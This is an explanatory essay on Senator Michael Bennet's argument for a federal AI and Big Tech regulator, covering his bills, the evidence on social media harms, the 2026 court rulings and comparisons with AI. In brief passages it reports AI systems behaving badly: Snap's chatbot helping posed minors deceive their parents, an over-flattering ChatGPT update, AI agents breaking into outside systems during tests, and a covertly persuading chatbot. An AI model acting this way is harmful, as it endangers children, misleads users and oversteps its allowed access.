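# Michael Bennet's argument that Congress must not repeat its social media failures with AI

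## What does Bennet say Congress got wrong, and what does he want done about AI?

Michael Bennet, a Democrat who has represented Colorado in the U.S. Senate since 2009, argues that Washington let social media grow for two decades almost without rules, harming children and democratic politics. He considers AI a more powerful technology and Congress no quicker to act than before, so he expects the same result unless a body with the right expertise has continuing authority to write rules. In May 2022 he proposed a permanent federal regulator for the largest technology companies, and a year later he expanded the proposal to cover AI.

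Bennet's argument uses several terms from American government. An expert agency is a permanent federal body with specialist staff that Congress empowers to write and enforce rules for one industry. One example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can be sold. An independent commission is an agency run jointly by several commissioners, whom the law tries to protect from being fired at will by the president. Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, this way. Section 230 is a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Preemption means that federal law or policy overrides state law. This matters because states have begun writing their own AI laws.

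Bennet bases his case partly on his own experience. In a September 2023 op-ed in The Hill, *We must create an independent expert agency for AI and 'Big Tech'*, he wrote "as a former school superintendent and member of the Senate Intelligence Committee". He ran Denver's public schools before he entered the Senate, and he puts children first in nearly everything he has said on the subject. His committee work informs his other main concern, which is democracy. In a 2023 speech in Boulder, *Social Media and Democracy*, he said that joining the committee had shown him how far the problem reached beyond American borders, and that this was why he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in 2020 to warn that Facebook had become authoritarians' "platform of choice" for suppressing opponents.

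He is also the father of three daughters. In June 2023, in remarks that his office released as *On Senate Floor, Bennet Makes the Case for a New Federal Body* (2023), he told the Senate that he was not blaming social media alone for teenage depression, but that as a father "I know it's played a role". His testimony is weak evidence of cause, but it explains why he speaks about the issue more passionately than is usual for a question of administrative law. Fourteen years in the Senate had also left him with a low opinion of the institution, which he described in The Hill as one that "can barely keep the lights on".

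### The four claims

Bennet has never set out his argument as a numbered list, but it comes apart into four claims.

1. Congress left social media unregulated, and social media did harm. In the floor speech Bennet spoke of "the harm from 20 years of unregulated social media". He means damage to teenagers' mental health above all, and also foreign propaganda and the decay of political debate. He puts the cause in the business model: companies that give their service away and sell advertising have to keep people looking at the screen, and no public body had any say in how they did it.

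2. AI is more powerful and could repeat the story. Writing to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, in a letter that his office published with *Bennet Lays Out AI Principles and Requirements* (2023), Bennet warned that a second failure of oversight with "more powerful technologies like AI would be disastrous". Part of the warning concerns timing. Social media platforms had also seemed to carry few risks when they were new, he wrote, and for that reason they grew up with few limits.

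3. Congress cannot keep up. "Technology is moving quicker than Congress could ever hope to keep up with," he said in May 2023, in a statement that Competition Policy International reported. A summary of his bill, Bennet and Welch's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, has a sharper version, in which Congress offers "narrow, reactive solutions after problems have arisen". His target there is case-by-case legislation, meaning a separate law for each problem once it has appeared.

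4. An expert agency can. In a second letter to Schumer, released as *After Senate AI Forum, Bennet Calls for New Independent Regulator* (2023), he wrote that a regulator could "keep pace with innovation, and write rules that adapt to new technology".

The last claim is about more than speed. Bennet told Axios in September 2023 that he wanted an agency to develop rules "through a common-law regulatory approach", building them up decision by decision, as judges do, instead of trying to foresee everything in a statute. He also wants the agency to bargain on the public's behalf. In the floor speech, he said the most important thing about it was that it would put the American people "in a negotiation with digital platforms". An agency might do one of these jobs well and the other badly, for example by understanding the technology but still giving way to the companies.

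In the announcement of the first bill, *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022), Bennet also argued that the existing enforcers, the FTC and the Justice Department, were not enough. He said they oversee the whole economy, lack specialist staff, and can only react to particular cases under existing statutes.

A reader could accept some of the four claims and reject others. One who accepts the first two could still prefer that Congress pass a privacy law or rewrite Section 230. Another could doubt that social media had much effect on teenagers and still think AI needs a specialist regulator. In Boulder, Bennet himself listed other steps Congress could take immediately, including limits on advertising aimed at children, antitrust action and reform of Section 230. On the Senate floor, he called an agency "the best solution" but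 also said that he had no monopoly on wisdom.

### How AI came into an argument about platforms

Bennet's argument predates the AI boom. He introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act on May 12, 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bill would create a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission. In support of it, Bennet's office cited harms including damage to teenagers' mental health, disinformation, and pressure on small businesses. The bill addressed AI only as software inside platforms, in a directive to assure "the fairness and safety of algorithms". Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, was among those who praised the bill when it was introduced.

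Bennet's Boulder speech of February 5, 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, was also about social media. It mentions machine learning only as the technology that picks what users see next. Bennet said parents had never agreed "to run a science experiment on our children" with it.

Six weeks later, on March 21, 2023, Bennet wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Snap, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta about chatbots. Repeating his earlier phrase, he accused Snap of enrolling American children in a "social experiment". Snap had just added a chatbot named My AI to Snapchat, an app that almost 60 percent of American teenagers used. Bennet cited responses that journalists and researchers had obtained by posing as children. The chatbot told a supposed 15-year-old, whose parents wanted Snapchat deleted, how to move the app to a device they did not know about. It helped a supposed 13-year-old plan how to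 lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Bennet asked the companies what safety features they had for young users, whether they had assessed the risks before release, how they audited their models, what they did with children's data, and how many staff worked on safety. He did not mention an agency. Axios later reported that he found the companies' answers about children unsatisfactory.

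Earlier complaints about social media concerned attention and comparison with others, but the letter was about chatbots giving children bad advice, privately and in a friendly tone. Children on social media mostly see other people's posts, in an order chosen by the company's software, whereas a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product.

Bennet reintroduced the bill on May 18, 2023, with Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, as co-sponsor. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had told a Senate hearing that he supported a new agency for AI (Axios, 2023). The new text dealt with AI more explicitly, though it was still a bill about platforms. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), the sponsors widened the definition of an "algorithmic process" to include content that algorithms generate and required certain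 platforms to carry out audits and publish risk assessments.

Bennet made all four claims in his floor speech of June 21, 2023. He said he shuddered to think what the country would look like if it allowed "the same story to work its way out with AI". He then asked why anyone would expect Congress to regulate technologies "moving at quantum speed", and said it was "not possible".

Comparing this with the Boulder speech shows fairly well what AI added to Bennet's argument. In February his main reason for an agency was that Congress lacked expertise in complicated industries, which had also been true of drugs and broadcasting. By June he was emphasizing speed much more. The commission proposed in 2022 would have come some twenty years late for social media, but Bennet could argue that the damage from AI was still preventable. That makes his argument more urgent but also harder to check, since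 it now depends on a forecast. A week after the speech, he applied it to politics in a letter about labeling synthetic content, which his office released as *Bennet Urges Digital Platforms and AI Developers to Label AI-Generated Content* (2023). He wrote that the tools of online deception had "outpaced our existing safeguards".

In September 2023 Schumer opened the AI Insight Forums, a series of Senate meetings on AI with technology executives and others. In a letter to Schumer on September 13, Bennet asked for rules requiring regular public risk assessments, outside audits of higher-risk systems (including technical tests for "dangerous capabilities"), visible marks on AI-generated content, disclosure when a user is talking to a machine, and rights over personal data. He wrote again on September 20 about who should write the rules, saying that "this moment requires a new federal agency".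 The two letters are compatible, but Congress could enact everything in the first without creating an agency. That same year Bennet was also backing narrower bills that would not create one, including a bill to require disclaimers on political advertisements that use AI-generated content.

The op-ed in The Hill dates from the same two weeks. Bennet began it with child psychologists in Colorado, who had described their patients and then their own children, before turning to the executives' meeting in Washington five days later. He wrote that AI would "supercharge these platforms' addictive algorithms and aggressive online surveillance". This worry differs from the one in the March letter, where the chatbot itself was the danger, and from the "dangerous capabilities" he wanted auditors to look for. When Bennet says that AI is more powerful than social media, he may mean any of these, and evidence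 for one does little to support the others.

Bennet told Axios that month that some Republicans felt trepidation about adding an agency, but that he also heard colleagues begin to admit that Congress lacked the expertise. Schumer had not endorsed the idea but said that it had support in the room. On January 23, 2024, Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024) wrote to Schumer again, this time with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who had their own rival agency bill. "Piecemeal efforts to regulate technology have failed," the senators wrote, according to The Hill.

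### The campaign for governor and the return to the Senate

The agency became less prominent over the next two years. In August 2025 Bennet joined a bipartisan group of senators who wrote to Meta after reports that its policies had let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. The senators questioned the company and asked it to stop targeting advertisements at minors. The press release, *Bennet, Schatz, Colleagues Press Meta for Safeguards Around Children's Engagement* (2025), mentioned the Commission only in its background paragraph.

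On October 8, 2025, Bennet's campaign for governor of Colorado announced a plan for children online in *Michael Bennet Releases Leading Policy Platform to Keep Colorado Kids Safe Online* (2025). Under the full plan, *Keeping Colorado's Kids Safe Online*, companies could not offer companion chatbots to anyone under 18 without guardrails against encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, illegal activity or sexually explicit exchanges. If a child seemed to be preparing to hurt themselves, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation, give contact details for mental health services and in some cases notify the parents. Social media companies would have to limit notifications at night and make children's accounts private by default. Bennet also wanted a statewide ban on phones in classrooms.

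The plan offers specific remedies for harms that had already appeared. A governor cannot create a federal agency, but the plan also has no state counterpart to the Commission that would revise those remedies as the products change. As a candidate for state office, Bennet was proposing roughly what he had told Congress would not work. The plan was more careful about cause than some of his speeches, since it said that the decline in young people's mental health has "no single cause" and named COVID-19 and economic strain alongside algorithms.

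In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that tried to preempt state AI laws without a new act of Congress. In *Bennet Statement on President Trump's Executive Order Blocking State-Level AI Laws* (2025), Bennet called the order "a dangerous overreach of power" that weakened Colorado's ability to protect children and consumers. He said Congress "can and must pass bipartisan legislation" and that states had to be free to act until it did. This does not contradict his earlier position, since creating an agency also takes legislation. But he did not mention an agency, and his claim that Congress "can" legislate is in some tension with his remark "It's not possible".

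Bennet did not campaign on technology at the end. When the public radio station KUNC asked him for his priorities in *Governor Candidate Conversations* (2026), he talked about housing costs, the Trump administration and climate change, and did not mention AI or social media. Both subjects came up, along with data centers and labor law, when he was a candidate guest on the Colorado Chamber's business podcast, in *Michael Bennet on Regulation, Innovation and Colorado's Business Climate*.

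Bennet lost the Democratic primary to Weiser on June 30, 2026, trailing by 10 percentage points when the Associated Press called the race. The Colorado Sun (2026) found that the two men differed little on policy except on a few issues such as climate and health care, and attributed much of Bennet's trouble to voters who never understood why he wanted to leave the Senate. The loss therefore doesn't show what voters thought of his technology policy. His Senate term runs until early 2029, and he has not made clear whether he will seek another.

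Within three months, on September 23, 2026, U.S. Senator Michael Bennet's office announced that he and Welch had released a proposal for a new federal agency "to Prevent Catastrophic AI Risk, Regulate Big Tech". The proposal succeeds the 2023 bill, and its title now puts AI risk before the regulation of Big Tech. The agency's name, now the Federal Digital Commission, no longer includes the word "Platform". The agency would review frontier AI models, the most capable ones, before their release and could pause a release. In 2023 Bennet had described his Commission as essentially a Federal Communications Commission, the regulator of broadcasting and telephones, for digital platforms. Clearance before release is closer to what the FDA does with drugs.

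At the federal level, Bennet still puts the agency first. His Senate technology page, *Comprehensive Regulation of Digital Platforms*, which his office wrote or updated after Congress passed its TikTok law in 2024, presents the older bill as his main answer. He would rely on state laws in the meantime, as the words "until then" in his December statement indicate. The larger change since 2022 is in the agency's purpose, which has shifted from addressing harms that parents could already describe to him to putting the risk of a future catastrophe first.

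He released it during a national argument over whether to slow the development of frontier AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, attribute that argument in part to a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic and to new cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems during tests. On the same day as Bennet and Welch, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed their own federal AI agency and a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Republican senators, meanwhile, blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

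## Did leaving social media unregulated harm children and democracy?

Bennet blames Congress's inaction on social media for harm to children and democracy. The inaction is easy to document, but researchers still disagree about how much harm the platforms did. It is even harder to say whether regulation would have prevented that harm, because few governments tried it until recently.

### What Congress passed and what stalled

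"Unregulated" somewhat overstates the case. Section 230 and a children's privacy law, both older than Facebook, still apply to the platforms. The FTC has also used its general powers against them, fining Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier privacy order. But no federal law dealt with how companies rank feeds or the features they use to keep teenagers scrolling.

| Subject | What Congress enacted | What stalled |
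|---|---|---|
| Children's privacy | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), 1998: companies need a parent's consent to collect data from children under 13 | An update extending protection to teenagers, which the Senate passed in 2024 |
| Liability for users' posts | Section 230, 1996, with an exception for sex trafficking added in 2018 | Broader reform |
| Children's online safety | TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025, against sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes | Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) |
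| General privacy | Nothing | American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which cleared a House committee 53–2 in 2022 and never reached the floor |
| TikTok | A 2024 law requiring its Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban | Enforcement, which President Trump repeatedly postponed in 2025 |

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is the best example for Bennet's complaint because it plainly had support. The bill would give platforms a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harms to minors such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. *Congress Never Regulated Social Media. Here Comes AI*, from the newsletter Wake Up To Politics, blames lobbyists for that outcome. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 to 117, but without the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online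 safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Several senators called that package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. A Senate committee then approved KOSA unanimously on August 5, which left the two chambers to work out their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). By then, more than four years had passed since senators first introduced KOSA.

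The TikTok law went from a House vote to a presidential signature in about six weeks, so Congress can act quickly when it sees a national security threat. In that case the executive branch, not Congress, failed to act.

### Bennet's figures on teenagers

In his Boulder speech, Bennet said that girls who use social media heavily report depression two to three times as often as girls who use it less or not at all. His footnote cites a 2021 Atlantic essay by Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University and the best-known proponent of the view that social media caused much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. The figure is a correlation, which could have several explanations. Heavy use may make girls depressed, but depressed girls may also spend more time on their phones, and loneliness or trouble at home could produce both.

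Bennet also said, citing The New York Times, that suicides among people aged 10 to 24 were 60 percent higher in 2018 than in 2007. Federal statistics roughly support this figure. *State Suicide Rates Among Adolescents and Young Adults Aged 10–24* (2020), by Sally Curtin of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports a rate of 6.8 deaths per 100,000 in 2007 and 10.7 in 2018, a rise of 57 percent. But this trend doesn't isolate the effect of social media. It starts in the year the first iPhone went on sale, when hardly any teenagers had a smartphone, and suicide was also becoming more common among middle-aged adults.

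His third figure came from inside Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to a 2019 company slide, published by The Wall Street Journal two years later, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who had already reported body image issues, and that most of the others in that group had reported no effect or an improvement. The researchers had asked girls what they thought Instagram did to them, and had no comparison group. The slide is therefore better evidence of what Meta knew than of what Instagram caused, and matters more in lawsuits than in research.

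Bennet's remaining statistic, that one in four teenagers say social media makes them feel worse about their lives, comes from a 2022 Pew Research Center survey. In the same survey, 80 percent said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. None of these figures establishes cause. Bennet partly concedes this. He said in Boulder that "we are still coming to understand the specific role" of social media and has told the Senate that it is not the only cause.

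### What experiments show about mental health

The best causal evidence comes from Facebook's early years, when the company opened the site to one college after another. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched the dates on which Facebook reached 775 American colleges with a long-running national survey of students' health. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same months at colleges still waiting for it. Because the company's schedule, rather than students' mental health, determined when each college got access, the comparison comes close to an experiment.

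Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. That would move a typical student from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of poor mental health. The economists estimated that the effect was about a fifth as large as that of losing a job. If scores follow a bell curve, even this small shift in the average would raise the share of students past a severe threshold from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

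The study supports Bennet's argument less than it first seems to. Facebook had no News Feed for nearly all of that period, and students used it on computers. The harm appears to have come from students comparing themselves unfavorably with their peers, rather than from the algorithms and advertising model that Bennet blames. Today's apps could well be worse, but the study can't show that, and its subjects were not children.

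Other economists have paid people to quit. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and randomly assigned some of those willing to leave to stay off the site for four weeks. Quitting freed up about an hour a day and improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. A much larger study by Allcott and others, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), covered more than 35,000 users before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook for six weeks, compared with people who left for one, and by 0.041 in the same comparison for Instagram. In an exploratory analysis, women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect, which fits Bennet's concern about girls, though all the participants were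 adults.

Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch think these experiments understate the harm. A teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, but if a whole school quit together, its students might go back to meeting in person. The objection is reasonable, and it is one reason to give weight to the college study, in which access changed for an entire campus at once.

Researchers on the other side point out that social media explains little of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a report by a committee of the U.S. National Academies, concluded that the research did not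 show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, but accepted that it harms some young people.

Newer studies that follow the same children over time have not settled the matter. In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (2025), Jason Nagata and colleagues tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When children's use rose above their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This pattern would be expected if social media caused some of the harm. Yet Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and reported in 2025 that time on social media did not predict later anxiety or depression.

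Together, these studies suggest that social media probably does modest harm on average and may seriously harm some teenagers. They don't support the claim that social media caused most of the rise in depression or suicide, and Bennet doesn't make that claim in his more careful statements.

### Russia, January 6 and the feed

Bennet's account of what Russia did in 2016 is well supported. He quoted the report of Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, on operations meant to sow discord. He was less precise when he spoke of "over ten million tweets" in connection with the 2016 election. The headline in his footnote attributes those tweets to Iranian as well as Russian accounts and dates them back to 2009.

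Gregory Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian propaganda on Twitter and changes in attitudes or voting. Their paper, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), linked survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the posts that appeared in their Twitter feeds in 2016. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and those users were mostly strong Republicans already. The study covered only Twitter, however, and could not measure how later news coverage of the operation affected Americans' trust in elections.

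For the 2020 election, outside academics worked with Meta on unusually large experiments. Andrew Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Over three months, people spent much less time on the apps, but their polarization and political knowledge did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for another 23,000 users and found no measurable effect on their attitudes. Allcott and colleagues found in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) that people who stopped using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks took less part in politics online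 but were no less polarized, and their views of the election's legitimacy did not significantly change.

These results are evidence against the simple claim that the algorithm radicalizes its users, but weaker evidence that the platforms are harmless. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study period, so the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues tested was not the usual one. Experiments on individuals also cannot measure how twenty years of social media changed newspapers, political parties or entire social circles.

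Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in about 1,250 people's feeds during the 2024 campaign. After ten days, their feelings toward the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Germain Gauthier and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), found that turning the ranked feed on moved users toward more conservative positions over seven weeks, but turning it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. If this also happens on other platforms, it may explain why switching off Meta's algorithm in 2020 changed so little.

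About January 6, 2021, Bennet told his Boulder audience, "I am convinced it would never have happened without social media." Organizers used social media to spread the false claim that Trump had won and to gather the crowd. But Trump was making the same claim on television and at rallies, and there is no way to test whether the attack would have happened without social media. The deactivation experiment does not help, because it ended around election day, before the campaign to overturn the result took off. Bennet's best example of political harm may be Myanmar, where United Nations investigators named Facebook as a significant factor in violence against the Rohingya minority. The company had repeatedly ignored calls to remove hate speech and hire people who knew the country.

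### What the courts decided in 2026

In March 2026 two juries ruled against Meta on successive days. One, in Los Angeles, heard the case of a 20-year-old woman, named in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. To get around Section 230, her lawyers attacked the apps' design, including endless feeds and videos that play automatically. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a "substantial factor" in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The jury awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Both companies have appealed, and Meta maintains that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

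A civil jury has to find only that a claim is more likely true than not, and a "substantial factor" need not be the main cause. The jurors were also deciding about only one person, so their verdict does not show how many other teenagers Instagram harmed. Likewise, an average effect near zero would not prove that it left Kaley unharmed.

In the other March verdict, New Mexico jurors set a penalty of $375 million. In August a judge there ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis. He ordered the company to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). This ruling comes closer to Bennet's claim because it concerns a whole population, but the judge reached it by weighing the views of opposing experts, and it adds no new measurement of harm.

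In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, the largest award, for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The award had little to do with children's health. Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that jurors had counted 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. The total came to $219 billion before the judge reduced it. A sum based on the number of violations doesn't measure the amount of harm.

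The case with the widest consequences ended without a verdict. In August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland over consumer protection law. The trial was also to cover claims by 29 states that the company had illegally collected children's data, with a jury that would only advise the judge, according to *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026). About a week after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month of its 2025 revenue, to settle with 47 states. The proposed terms include a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on "like" counts, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026).

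Individual cases also kept ending early. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Florida teenager dropped his suit against Meta in July, days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him. When a second Los Angeles trial opened in late October, Meta settled during jury selection. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap settled soon afterwards. Settlements bring money and sometimes new safeguards, but they add little knowledge about whether the platforms caused harm, because both sides avoid a ruling on that question.

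The lawsuits are further evidence against calling social media "unregulated", because the states sued under COPPA and general consumer protection law, and Kaley sued for negligence. But the lawsuits also support Bennet's complaint about delay. The states obtained limits on usage time and notifications from one company, in a settlement reached during a trial, sixteen years after Instagram's launch.

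### What happened where governments did regulate

There is no clean historical test of whether earlier rules would have helped, because no large democracy had rules on feeds or addictive design during the 2010s, when teenagers' mental health was worsening. Bennet noted that anxiety and self-harm had also surged in Canada and Britain, but those countries had no such rules either, so comparing them with the United States can't show whether regulation would have helped. The evidence has to come from laws that are only a few years old.

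Australia has gone furthest. Since December 10, 2025, it has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Its internet regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 before the ban and again about three months after it began. The share with accounts on restricted platforms fell from 52 to 42 percent, but more than eight in ten still used the platforms, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Most used them as often as before, and parents knew less about what their children were doing. The regulator blamed the companies for ineffective age checks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026).

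Independent researchers at the University of Newcastle found much the same when they followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still on restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15 and 19 percent said they had used a fake account. Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

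Neither study measured a change in mental health, and three months would have been too short to expect one. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reported that the Australian government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age. Drinking ages do some good although many teenagers break them. Even so, the early results count against assuming that a rule will work once a legislature has passed it. Age limits may also be too narrow a remedy. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research indicating that parents, schools and the age at which children start may matter as much as restricting access. Australia's parliament has since turned to platforms' design and conduct. The Australian Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital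 Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) covers a bill that would add a duty of care and risk assessments, an approach much closer to KOSA than to a ban.

Britain began with a duty of care. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce risks to children, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, has enforced the main children's duties since July 2025. That is too recent for any effects to show up in health statistics. But Britain is now among the countries advancing age restrictions like Australia's, so its politicians evidently do not think the duties are enough.

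The European Union has the clearest case of a regulator acting early. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks and submit to audits, and bans ads targeted at minors using their personal data. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain, TikTok Lite, that rewarded users with points for watching videos and inviting friends. The European Commission opened proceedings within weeks, saying TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and that August it made a binding commitment to keep them out of the EU. Removing features that hundreds of millions of people already use has been much slower. The Commission opened its wider investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design, including endless scrolling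 and autoplay, broke the law.

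## Does the lesson of social media apply to AI?

The warning that U.S. Senator Michael Bennet sent to Schumer on September 13, 2023, relies on a comparison between AI and social media platforms, whose harms were recognized late. The lesson applies only if AI resembles social media in the ways that caused harm and if early rules are likely to address the right problems.

Early attempts to regulate social media are less encouraging than Bennet allows. In July 2006 the House voted 410 to 15 for the Deleting Online Predators Act, which would have made schools and libraries with federal internet subsidies block social networking sites such as MySpace. Lawmakers were afraid of strangers approaching children, a different danger from the design that Bennet blames. The Senate never passed the bill, and Facebook introduced News Feed, the forerunner of that design, about six weeks after the House vote.

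### What carries over

Many of the companies building AI chatbots also run social media platforms. Bennet wrote to five companies about chatbots in March 2023, including Meta, Snap and YouTube's owner, Alphabet, which all run large social platforms. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. People tell chatbots things they would never post, so this data may be more personal than anything the platforms collected before.

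Young people have also started using AI products before anyone knows their effects. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital conducted an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that a third had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

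That last result has the same weakness as Bennet's figures on depression, since lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. The survey is also somewhat reassuring, because about 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have one. But Gallup did not survey anyone under 15, and Bennet worries most about children.

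The newest experiments on political influence point in two directions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI) and Oxford found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Getting someone to give money is a harder test of persuasion than getting them to change a survey answer.

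In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to the usual fear about social media, that it influences people without their noticing. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

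The covert chatbot had about as little effect as the changes that Meta and outside academics made to Facebook's feed in 2020. One likely reason is that few people spend much of their time with a chatbot discussing one economic policy. A one-point shift could still matter in a close election if the effect held for candidates as well as policies, and companies could keep trying to persuade people for longer than eight weeks. Still, the two experiments suggest that AI's political power is more like a very good canvasser's than a feed's. Bennet's proposed labels and disclosures would do little to limit that power, since the chatbot that changed people's views most had no hidden purpose.

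### Where the two technologies differ

AI's makers have warned about it from early on, in terms nobody at Facebook used about its product in 2006. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI was then calling for the government to license the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

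The contrast is smaller than it looks, though. Mark Zuckerberg also asked for regulation, in a 2019 op-ed in The Washington Post, but his company still resisted particular bills. Large AI companies and their trade groups have likewise lobbied to block state AI laws, as Alvarez (2025) documented in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. If anything, the early warnings make Bennet's charge against Congress more serious, because lawmakers could hardly say, as they could with social media, that they had not understood AI in time.

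The business model differs more. Bennet blames advertising for the harm of social media, but AI companies sell many of their products by subscription, and a subscriber who chats for hours costs the company more in computing than one who gets an answer and leaves. Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, however, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. A company can also end up with a product that flatters people even without advertisers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions in training. So Bennet's diagnosis fits free chatbots and companion apps fairly well, but hardly applies to a coding tool that a bank pays for.

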